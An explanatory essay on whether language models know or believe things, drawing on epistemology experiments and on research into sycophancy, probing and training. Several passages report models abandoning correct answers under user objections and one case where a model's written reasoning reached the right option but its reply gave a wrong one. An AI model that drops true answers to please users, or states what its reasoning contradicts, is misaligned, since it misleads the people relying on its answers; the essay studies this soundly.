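# Knowing and believing in language models, and whether training data predict what a model learns

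## Knowledge, belief and what training puts into a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about history, medicine and law. Because the answers are often right, people naturally say that the models know things. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how literally to take that description, and about whether a model that knows something also believes it.

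In a short conversation, a user asks a chat model for the capital of the United Kingdom, and the model answers London. When the user replies that this is completely false, the model apologises and says the capital is Edinburgh. Later the user asks for the straight-line distance from the UK capital to Paris. The model gives about 340 kilometres, which is the distance from London; the distance from Edinburgh is about 870 kilometres. What does this model know about the capital, and what does it believe?

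The conversation is a composite, and some of its steps have stronger evidence than others. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the switch from London to Edinburgh as an illustration. The researchers then put 2,310 scripted objections to each of 14 models. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies and dropped it in 15%, though the rate of dropping ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Only 1.5% of replies substituted a different claim, so it is unusual for a model to volunteer Edinburgh. It is less unusual if the user names the wrong city. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of an objection from the effect of the answer the objector supplies. When the user's message contained a plausible wrong answer, models switched to it from many correct answers, while a bare "I think that's wrong"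 unsettled their answers without steering them towards any particular alternative.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, recorded a real exchange of this kind. Qwen3-32B, an open model that can write out its reasoning before it replies, had correctly answered a multiple-choice question about where in the throat tonsillar tissue lies. The user asked, "Are you sure?" In its written reasoning, the model reviewed the options and again reached the correct one, C, but it then answered D. The model was also tested on 700 general-knowledge questions, with eight rounds of objections to each. In about half of the cases where it first switched to a wrong answer, its written reasoning still reached the right option. But written reasoning is also output, so these results show a disagreement between two pieces of text and not directly what happens inside the model.

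The evidence for the distance calculation is the least direct. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models a false premise and a problem that took several steps to solve. The models often ignored the premise and reasoned from what they had learned in training. The experimenters supplied the false claim, whereas in the London case the model has just asserted it, so the result only makes the last step plausible.

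A person who behaved like this might never have been sure about London, or might have been sure and given way to be agreeable. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes the corresponding point about models, which change an answer only when the user's influence outweighs how firmly they held it. The rate at which a model changes its answers therefore depends on both, and a low rate may mean a firm answer or an unpersuasive user.

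### Justified true belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the traditional philosophical analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, someone knows a proposition exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they have adequate grounds for believing it.

The analysis is less traditional than its name suggests. According to the same entry, philosophers first spelled it out in the twentieth century, while arguing against it.

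The least controversial condition on knowledge is that the claim must be true. Someone can be certain that Edinburgh is the capital of the United Kingdom and still not know it, because it is false. Beliefs can be false, so in the London case someone could believe either answer but could know only that the capital is London.

The belief condition requires something closer to commitment than to fairly high confidence, though a few philosophers hold that a person can know something without believing it. The justification condition is meant to rule out beliefs that are true only by luck. A man who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

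A justified belief can still be true by luck. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, describes Smith, who has applied for a job. Smith has strong evidence that a rival, Jones, will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he unknowingly has ten coins in his own pocket too. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, yet it seems wrong to say that he knew. Most philosophers now accept that truth, belief and justification are not enough for knowledge, but they have not agreed on a fourth condition.

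A similar case is easy to construct for a language model. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that a country's capital is its largest city. The rule wrongly gives Sydney for Australia but correctly gives London for the United Kingdom. Testing the model only on the United Kingdom would not distinguish it from one that has learned that London is the capital.

Research on language models mostly uses a much less demanding definition of knowledge than the traditional analysis. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace a common usage to a 2019 definition, on which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". They point out that a model may answer Berlin here but Hamburg when the sentence is worded differently. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a slightly stricter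 standard, on which a model "demonstrably knows" a multiple-choice question if it answers correctly and still does so after the experimenters swap the options around. The model in the London case may well know the capital by that standard, because the standard doesn't consider how a model responds to an objection.

Tests of belief cover a wider range of behaviour. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) ask whether a model will affirm a claim, support it with reasons and draw other conclusions from it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures what the model states when asked and which action it chooses. The London conversation gives mixed results on both tests. After the objection, the model endorses Edinburgh but calculates from London, and neither definition includes a rule for deciding which should count for more.

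### From training text to weights

How a model uses a fact depends on how it learned that fact. A model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) give the example of a model that receives "The cat sat on the" and assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To write a whole paragraph, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

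Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, called the loss. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If p was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if p was 0.9, it is about 0.1. The program then uses a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the network's numbers slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more text.

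That formula has no term for truth. If a page in the training text contains the claim that Edinburgh is the capital, predicting that page well means predicting "Edinburgh". Goldstein and Levinstein grant that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, but they argue that models come to represent it anyway because doing so improves their predictions.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a conversational assistant. Often, people or other AI systems rate replies, and developers then train the model to produce more replies like those rated highly. This training could encourage habits like the apology in the London conversation.

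Both phases change the weights, the numbers in the network that hold whatever it has learned and stay fixed after training. Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from those weights for each new input, as the input passes through a stack of layers.

This difference affects what it means to say that a model has lost a fact. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports experiments in which Gemma-2-9B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a wrong hint attributed to a board-certified physician. Where the hint changed the model's answer, the researchers tried to read the correct option from the later layers' activations. The accuracy of these readings fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The paper calls this erasure. But a hint in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so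 any erasure applies only to that input, and the same question without the hint starts from the same stored material as before.

The tool for such readings is usually a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether some information can be read from them. Tran's is typical. For each question, Tran took the activations from the model's last layer, averaged them over the tokens of the answer into a list of numbers h, and rescaled them. A standard statistical fit then found a second list v such that

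s = σ(v · h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

comes out near 1 when the model's answer was correct and near 0 when it was wrong. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from a model, but not that the model uses it or that the probe measures the property it was meant to measure. Tran fitted the probe on first answers, froze it and applied it again after the user had replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when a wrong answer changed to the right one, as a measure of truth should, but it also rose when a wrong answer stayed wrong. The score therefore seemed to track whether the model was keeping to its current answer, and correctness only incidentally. On four of the other models, this pattern did not hold for questions outside the set Tran had used to fit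 the probe.

Developers choose a language model's training data, architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect) and training objective, but no one writes the resulting knowledge into the weights the way an editor writes an encyclopedia entry. The weights are billions of numbers that gradient descent has repeatedly adjusted. Developers can't look up a fact in them as they would look up a row in a database, so they have to run tests to find out what the model has learned, much as outsiders do.

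Goldstein and Levinstein discuss one small, clear example, Othello-GPT, at length. Researchers trained the model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, and probes on its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The model had learned to represent something like a board. This is a problem for what *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the deflationary view, that a model trained on a task as rudimentary as next-token prediction has no understanding at all.

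Chance also affects what a model learns. Otherwise identical training runs can differ in their seed, the random choice of starting weights and data order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained small models of five sizes with nine new seeds each and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlying runs. Seeds can still differ greatly on a particular skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which performance improved steadily with model size under one seed but jumped suddenly under another.

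### Two questions, and three things to predict

The first question is whether it makes sense to say that a language model knows the capital is London while it believes, or at least asserts, something else. The second is whether anyone can predict from the training data what a model will know. The second question depends on the first, because nobody can check such a prediction without first deciding what counts as knowing. The model in the London conversation knows the capital if a correct answer to a direct question is enough, but not if it has to keep to that answer when someone objects, even though its training data and weights are the same in both cases.

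"Predictable" is ambiguous too, because there are several things one might want to predict, and the London conversation contains an instance of each. One is recall, which the model showed when it first answered. Forecasting recall would mean using the training text to predict which facts the finished model will give when someone asks for them directly. The natural predictor is how often a fact occurs in the text, although the Berlin and Hamburg example suggests that the answer may depend on how the question is worded.

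The model also showed an ability when it worked out a distance. A model can learn to calculate distances between cities even if the training text doesn't give the distance between every pair. Forecasts of abilities usually start from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. But some abilities are emergent, meaning that they are absent in smaller models and appear without warning in larger ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that they can also appear abruptly during a single training run, at a point that varies with the random seed. For such abilities, forecasters may be able to offer only a probability.

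Finally, giving way to the user, as the model did, is a disposition. Training can change a disposition without changing the facts a model has learned, so even a perfect forecast of what the model will recall could miss the change. It is also unclear which part of the training data to inspect. Many researchers attribute the habit of giving way to fine-tuning on human approval, reasoning that a model rewarded for approval will learn to seek it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a contrary finding from the OLMo-3 models, in which a pattern of activations tied to the habit appears very early in pretraining and remains unchanged in the finished assistant. Researchers still disagree about where this disposition came from, even though they can examine the OLMo models at successive stages of training.

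## Can anyone know something without believing it?

Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, think that knowledge entails belief, so anyone who knows that it is raining necessarily believes that it is raining. This view, called the entailment thesis, is the source of the belief condition in "justified true belief". Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, complain that defenders of the thesis seldom argue for it, and instead treat it as obvious and wait for a convincing counterexample.

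There are some arguments that knowledge requires belief, though. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, point out how odd it sounds to grant that a man knows he has hands and then deny that he believes it. They also think of knowledge as fitting one's mind to the world, and someone who doesn't believe a truth seems to have failed to do that. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, add that a listener can challenge a speaker's right to assert something by replying "That isn't true", "You don't know that" or "You don't believe that". They explain that all three replies work because a speaker needs knowledge to assert something, and knowledge requires both truth and belief. They find it implausible that truth, knowledge and belief are three separate requirements. But their argument is weakened by the fact that "You don't believe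 that" sounds like an accusation of insincerity, which is a fault in its own right.

### The unconfident examinee

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a student, Jean, who is certain he knows no English history. When quizzed on dates, including the year Queen Elizabeth died, Jean feels that he is guessing but gets many right. Surprised, he concludes that he knew some English history after all. Radford thought Jean had known that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it.

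Jean gets the dates right because he once learned them and has retained them, not by chance. Radford later summarized this as "He remembers, so he knows."

Most defenders of the entailment thesis replied that if Jean doesn't believe the date, he doesn't know it either. David Armstrong suggested in 1969 that Jean might hold two conflicting beliefs, one that Elizabeth died in 1603 and one that she did not. Armstrong also said that the case was too unclear to test a theory. Nearly twenty years later, Radford answered that perhaps the case was clear, and that philosophers couldn't see this because they had learned the traditional analysis from too narrow a range of examples. If he was right, people who had never studied the analysis should be more willing than philosophers to accept knowledge without belief.

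### Asking people who are not philosophers

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this on passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison, who each got a candy bar for filling in a short questionnaire. They wrote five stories:

- Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth's death and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, can't recall it and writes "1603" as a guess.
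- Ben has read an email about a closed bridge. The next morning he drives his usual route towards it, tapping his fingers to music.
- Juliet, a professor, says that student athletes are as capable as other students and has excellent evidence for it, but she goes on treating them as less intelligent.
- Jamie has just watched a horror film in which aliens hatch from taps. She shouts in alarm when a friend turns on the tap for a glass of water.
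- Tim insists that his wife is faithful, despite two years of clues and an outright confession, but he becomes anxious whenever she is late home.

Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question about what the character either knew or believed. Thirty people answered each version, 300 in all.

| Story | Fact in question | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
|---|---|---|---|
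| Kate | Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Ben | The bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet | Athletes are as capable as others | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie | Only water will come out | 83% | 30% |
| Tim | His wife is cheating | 87% | 67% |
| All five | | 77% | 41% |

The gap was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie. Nobody answered both questions, so the survey didn't directly measure how many people would ascribe knowledge and deny belief. But if the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 50% (87 minus 37) would say that Kate knew but did not believe.

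People don't withhold "believes" just because "knows" also applies and the weaker word would suggest doubt. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this with a version in which Kate writes 1613, which is wrong, so she can't know it, and only 27% said that she believed it. Another test was less favorable to their view. When the question used "think" instead of "believe", 77% said that Kate thought Elizabeth had died in 1603. They suspect that respondents took "think" to mean something like "guess", but the answer also fits the idea that people credit Kate with some kind of belief.

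Forty more people answered the question in the abstract, and 21 of them said that someone can know something without believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wanted to show that Radford's reaction was common, so that philosophers could no longer defend the entailment thesis just by calling it obvious. They don't claim that a survey can settle a philosophical dispute.

### Capacity and tendency

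Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel draw on Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to explain what knowledge is if it is not a kind of belief. Ryle held that "know" and "believe" both describe dispositions, meaning how a person would behave or respond in various situations, rather than events in the mind. But he thought they were dispositions of very different types. "Know" is a capacity verb, used to say that a person is able to get something right. "Believe" is a tendency verb that describes how a person is inclined to think, speak and act, and it doesn't imply success.

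Ryle did not explicitly conclude that someone could have the capacity without the tendency, but later philosophers did. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet can act on what she has learned about athletes but tends not to, and Ben can recall that the bridge is closed but tends to forget it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel treat these characters as in-between cases of belief. They think a person whose words and actions conflict neither clearly believes nor clearly fails to believe, just as someone with thinning hair is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. This would explain why Armstrong found Radford's example unclear, and it fits the survey, where respondents agreed more about knowledge than about belief.

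Rose and Schaffer object that this account predicts the same result for all five stories, since every character seems to have the capacity without a steady tendency. But only three of the stories produced a significant gap. I don't think the objection is strong.

The gaps for Ben's and Tim's stories were 17 and 20 points, which can easily fall short of statistical significance when only thirty people answer each question.

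### Believing without thinking of it

Rose and Schaffer argue more convincingly that Kate believes the date after all. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought that someone is consciously endorsing, from dispositional belief, which is information available to the mind for endorsement. Most adults know that 7 + 5 = 12, even while asleep, but they consciously think it only now and then. If knowledge required occurrent belief, people would know very little at any given moment. So the entailment thesis has to be about dispositional belief.

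Kate clearly has no occurrent belief about 1603. Whether she has a dispositional one is less obvious, because someone disposed to endorse a date should do so when asked, and Kate was asked in the exam. Rose and Schaffer reply that a disposition can be present and fail to show. A fragile glass in good packaging does not shatter when struck, but it is still fragile. Kate's panic similarly keeps her disposition from showing. The date is still in her memory, and it presumably guided her "guess".

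Their first experiment strengthened the case against their own view. They asked the same people both questions about Kate, and 18 of 35 said that she knew but did not believe, very close to the 50% minimum from the original survey. They then reworded the belief question to explain that "believe" meant only that Kate still had the date stored in her mind, whether or not she could recall it. With that wording, 28 of 46 people said she both knew and believed, and only 9 said she knew but did not believe.

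The philosopher Joshua Knobe suggested to Rose and Schaffer that this wording might simply give respondents a new meaning for "believe". So they went back to the plain word and changed the story instead. They added Dave, who had studied with Kate but was asleep during the exam, and asked about him first. Most respondents (83%) said that Dave believed Elizabeth died in 1603. When asked about Kate next, 25 of 53 ascribed both knowledge and belief to her, and 10 ascribed only knowledge. Responses to Jamie's story shifted in much the same way. The experiment with Dave is more persuasive than the one with the new wording, because it kept the original question about Kate.

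The reply works for Kate, but it leaves a smaller disagreement than it seems to. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel say that knowledge seems to require only that information is stored and available to guide action. Rose and Schaffer require almost the same thing for dispositional belief. On both accounts, Kate has stored the date but fails to use it normally. The accounts differ mainly over whether storing the date is enough to count as believing it.

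Juliet is harder to explain. Rose and Schaffer accept that nothing is temporarily blocking her belief; her words and conduct are in lasting conflict. They suspect that disapproval of her prejudice distorts people's answers. When they retested her story, 26 of 42 people ascribed knowledge without belief. Only 12 of 43 did so for a morally neutral story about an absent-minded professor, who thinks it is Saturday but follows his Wednesday routine. But the stories also differ in another way: Juliet says what is true but acts against it, while the absent-minded professor thinks something false but acts on the truth. That reversal could explain the drop. Rose and Schaffer also allow that Juliet may be a new kind of counterexample if moral disapproval is not merely a bias here.

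### Storing a claim and accepting it

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, ran four further studies and proposed that belief requires mental assent, while knowledge does not. Buckwalter and colleagues describe two of the stories used in these studies. In one, Cassie, a border collie, barks four times when someone asks her for 2 + 2, and 28% of respondents said that she knew the answer but did not believe it. In the other, Karen's parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still holds that view at university. In her physics exam she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true and gets full marks. 46% of respondents said that she knew that the earth revolves around the sun but did not believe it.

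Karen is a more serious problem for the entailment thesis than Kate. She has learned the claim and rejects it, and her rejection isn't due to panic or forgetting.

Buckwalter and colleagues deal with Karen's case by distinguishing thin from thick belief. Thin belief is just representing a claim as true and storing it, while thick belief also involves something such as emotional endorsement, open assent or a willingness to act on the claim. They argue that knowledge entails only thin belief. When they gave people Karen's original story, 11% said that she believed the earth goes round the sun. When they asked another group whether she thought so "at least on some level", 66% said yes. The share ascribing knowledge without belief was 37% with the original question and 12% with the reworded one.

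The phrase "at least on some level" is generous, and it alone could explain why people ascribed belief. Buckwalter and colleagues therefore added it to the knowledge question too, and only 8% then ascribed knowledge without belief. They also used the phrase in a question about Sloan, a student who has done no work and picks the right answer in a multiple-choice exam at random. Only 28% said that he thought, on some level, that his answer was right, so most people did not treat a blind guess as a thin belief.

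These results save the entailment thesis by weakening it. If Karen thinly believes that the earth goes round the sun, she presumably also believes that it doesn't, and you can't predict much about what she would say at home from her thin belief. Buckwalter and colleagues accept that knowledge may not entail thick belief. That concedes much of what Radford wanted, because Jean could give the date but lacked confidence in it.

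### Knowledge as the more basic notion

All of this assumes that belief is a simpler notion than knowledge. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that belief is not conceptually prior to knowledge, so philosophers should not expect to define knowledge as belief plus some further conditions. He still holds that knowledge entails belief. The two claims are compatible. Being red, for example, entails being coloured, but nobody can define red as "coloured" plus something else.

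*Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) makes a related claim about psychology, that recognising what others know is a more basic ability than recognising what they believe. In one of the experiments it reviews, rhesus monkeys watched a person see an object go into one of two boxes. The monkeys looked longer when she reached into the wrong box, which suggests that they expected her to choose the right one. But when the object moved while she was looking away, so that she had a false belief about where it was, they looked equally long whichever box she chose, apparently because they had no expectation about what she would do.

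Similarly, children can often judge what someone knows at three, but typically succeed with false beliefs only at four or later. Adults also judge whether someone "knows" something faster than whether they "think" it, in both English and French. If people judged knowledge by first establishing belief and then checking for extra features, they should judge belief faster.

Some of this evidence is disputed. For example, three sets of studies suggest that great apes can represent false beliefs, and Bender and Gatewood object that the relationship between knowledge and belief is more complex and depends partly on culture and language. Even if Phillips and colleagues are right, their evidence shows how people recognise knowledge, not that anyone can know something without believing it. Similarly, a child can recognise water without having heard of hydrogen, though all water contains hydrogen.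 Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, a commentary on their paper, treats knowledge as more than being right about something but accepts that it entails true belief.

Researchers can test what a language model can get right separately from what it tends to say. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, with and without pressure, and examine its activations as it answers. Kate, by contrast, sits her exam only once, and nobody can inspect her memory.

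## Accounts of what a language model knows or believes

Whether tests of a language model measure knowledge, belief or neither depends on what those words mean for a program. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, which lead to different conclusions even about the London conversation, in which the model accepts Edinburgh as the capital but still calculates from London.

### Five definitions of knowledge

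Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a model can meet or fail. They start with belief, which they define as giving a claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. The comparison matters because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. For the claim about London, the test is how much more confidence the model gives to London than to Edinburgh, Manchester and other cities.

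They also define a stricter notion, belief+. A model believes+ a claim if it believes the claim, believes everything that follows logically from it, and believes nothing that implies it is false. The model may well believe that the capital is London when it first answers, but it can't believe+ this once it has accepted that the capital is Edinburgh.

The table lists the five definitions, the philosopher Fierro and colleagues associate with each, and how the model in the London conversation would fare.

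| Definition | The model knows a claim if | Does it know that London is the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | the claim is true and the model believes+ it | No, because it later accepts Edinburgh |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | the claim is true, the model believes it, and its grounds are partly interpretable | At first, if someone can find those grounds |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | the claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Yes, if the model has such a bank and London is in it |
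| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | the claim is true and the model believes it purely out of concern for truth | Unclear, because there is no agreed test for that concern |
| Successful prediction (Austin) | the model probably knows the claim, and its relevant consequences, in the first sense | Partly, because it gets the distance right but accepts Edinburgh |

Belief+ is too strict for people as well as models. Anyone who believed+ the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved yet. Austin's definition is more realistic because it covers only relevant consequences and requires only that the model probably gets them right. It also resembles how some researchers check a deliberate edit to a model. After changing the team a model gives for the footballer Lionel Messi, for example, they also ask it which league he plays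 in and which country he lives in.

The justification condition, by contrast, is too easy to meet, because a model's grounds can be interpretable without being good. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a written rationale, a citation or a method for tracing an answer back to training texts might supply the justification. But a model that had learned that every capital is its country's largest city could give a clear rationale for answering "London", even though the reasoning would be bad.

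The third definition departs from Williamson's own view that people can know only truths. Fierro and colleagues formulate it without requiring the claim to be true, and in its most extreme version the knowledge bank contains whatever the model outputs. The model would then know that the capital is London and, a minute later, know that it is Edinburgh.

Experts disagree on which definition to use. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, and found that the two groups preferred different definitions.

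### From right answers to beliefs

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul take a more lenient approach, based on what models can do. They credit models with instrumental knowledge, a set of abilities. On this account, a model knows that London is the capital of the UK if it reliably produces appropriate text when that fact is relevant, whether in a quiz, a letter or a travel plan. Yildirim and Paul contrast this with worldly knowledge, the kind humans have, which draws on a structured picture of things and how they affect one another. They think models may have some worldly knowledge too.

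In 2026 Paul took the idea further, arguing that reliable next-word generation supports a thin kind of belief and justification, without consciousness or humanlike understanding. The model would believe that the capital is London in roughly the way that Karen, who rejects what her physics course taught her, thinly believes that the earth goes round the sun. It is harder to say how reliable a model has to be. If only plain questions count, the model in the London conversation passes easily. If objections from users count too, only some models would pass.

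Goddu, Noë and Thompson object in *LLMs don't know anything* that Yildirim and Paul treat a language model as an agent when it is only a model. A weather simulation can forecast rain correctly, but few people would say that it knows it will rain. Paul's thin notion of knowledge avoids part of this objection because it doesn't require anything like a human mind, but it also makes it harder to explain why the weather simulation doesn't have thin knowledge too.

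According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. They argue this directly, without first choosing a theory of belief and checking whether models satisfy it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) supports a similar starting point. It argues that the everyday habit of ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models is some evidence that they have them, although further evidence could overturn it. It recommends greater caution about consciousness, which is a more demanding notion.

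A related argument is that models can name the capital of France, so they know it, and whoever knows something believes it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes this as the easiest way to argue that models have beliefs. The claim that whoever knows something believes it is the entailment thesis. If that thesis holds only for thin belief, as Buckwalter and colleagues concluded, the argument shows only that models have thin beliefs.

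The paper also points out two gaps in the argument. First, people can learn what the capital is by asking a model even if the model doesn't know it, just as they can learn it from an atlas. Second, a mind can represent something without believing it. Someone who believes that Edinburgh is the capital has made a mistake, but someone who merely imagines it hasn't. So finding information inside a model isn't enough to show that the model believes it.

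### Representing the world and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models satisfy existing theories of mind. They divide this question into whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

Different theories of representation require that internal states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, or result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations, and argue that the models meet all five conditions to a significant degree.

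Researchers trained probes on the activations of Llama-2 models and used them to read off the positions of cities and landmarks, which closely matched real geography. This suggests that a model can represent where a city such as London is. The relation between a capital and its country also corresponds to a difference between vectors, which is similar for Paris and France and for Tokyo and Japan. Training keeps the weight settings that reduce prediction error, somewhat as evolution keeps useful traits.

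Researchers have to alter a representation to show that it affects behaviour. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, the prompt "I ate these" should make "apples" more likely than "apple" as the next word. If researchers edit the activations for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, they have evidence that the model uses the edited representation. They could run a similar test for London by altering the representation of the UK capital and checking whether the model gives a different distance to Paris.

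Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Models that have learned a fact in the form "A is B" can fail when asked about it in the form "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them slightly.

They are less sure that models have the dispositions that belief requires, and which dispositions those are depends on the theory. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because an action reveals a belief only in combination with a desire. If the model wants to tell the truth, its switch to Edinburgh is evidence that it now believes Edinburgh is the capital. If it wants to please the user, it may still believe that the capital is London, and its calculation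 from London supports that reading.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. The model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to sometimes say things it doesn't believe. Or each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs. The first explanation could account for almost any change of answer, so it needs separate evidence that models change their answers mainly when users would welcome the change.

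AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as code editors and web browsers, provide better evidence of dispositions to act. A coding agent may break a job into parts, run tests and revise its plan if a test fails, and a natural explanation is that it believes a certain file contains a bug. But users set the agent's goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. They also cite an argument that alignment training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, but they leave the question open.

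According to representationalism, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think that this theory will be easier to apply, because researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model. In a 2024 paper, Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it generally matches the truth on subjects that the model should have learned about.
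- Coherence: its values fit together, so that a high value for London as the capital goes with a low one for Edinburgh.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, and not only for capitals.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its outputs.

A single fact can't meet all four conditions. A correct answer about London contributes a little to accuracy, and the distance calculation suggests use, but establishing uniformity requires testing many other subjects. The conditions also allow false beliefs, since a representation can be accurate in general and still wrong about one capital. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein considered the evidence that models have beliefs inconclusive.

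The two theories could therefore disagree about the London conversation. An interpretationist would ask which beliefs and desires best predict the model's replies. A representationalist would ask whether the objection changed the internal state that guides those replies, and would have to measure that state to find out.

### Three sceptical arguments

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, the model has only worked out which words are likely to come next, given the patterns in human text. It does the same when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" or writes that Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire, though people can tell that the first example is a fact, the second a nursery rhyme and the third fiction. Shanahan therefore distinguishes knowing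 that "London" is likely to follow "The capital of the United Kingdom is" from knowing that London is the capital. Shanahan allows that a model stores knowledge, but an encyclopedia also does this without knowing anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world improves prediction, so a model that has to continue a physics textbook will do better if it has learned some physics. Shanahan had considered a similar reply and objected that a model has no access to an external reality against which to check its words, whatever mechanisms it develops.

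Shanahan's answer is less convincing for current systems than for the simple question-answering program it describes. Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the whole system around it and accepts that it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but denies that this simple program has any. A system that looks up a country's capital on a government website before it replies has some way to check its answer, although it is still comparing one text with another. The Frodo example remains a good challenge, because a model that represents both London and the Shire might not mark one as real and the other as fictional.

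Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots have knowledge in the practical sense that books do. He finds it hard to see how they could believe anything, because he thinks believing involves committing to a claim despite uncertainty.

Broersen's main claim is that a chatbot's stated knowledge never guides its behaviour in conversation. A chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move, or apologise for a mistake and then repeat it. He doesn't think more training would remove these failures. He imagines a model trained on texts that misstate the rules of chess but record only legal games. It would learn both patterns, so it would play legally but misstate the rules, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. He concludes that when a real chatbot acts in line with what it says, it does so only because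 the people who wrote its training texts mostly did the same.

The thought experiment shows that predicting tokens doesn't guarantee a connection between stated knowledge and behaviour, but training on ordinary text may still create one. If the fact that London is the capital helps to predict many kinds of text, a model may do better to store it once and reuse it than to learn each pattern separately. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research that traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it combined separately stored facts to answer questions. This is evidence that training can create the connection, at least for factual reasoning, though it doesn't explain the illegal chess moves. The London conversation provides mixed evidence, because accepting Edinburgh doesn't affect the distance, as Broersen would expect, but the distance agrees with the model's first answer.

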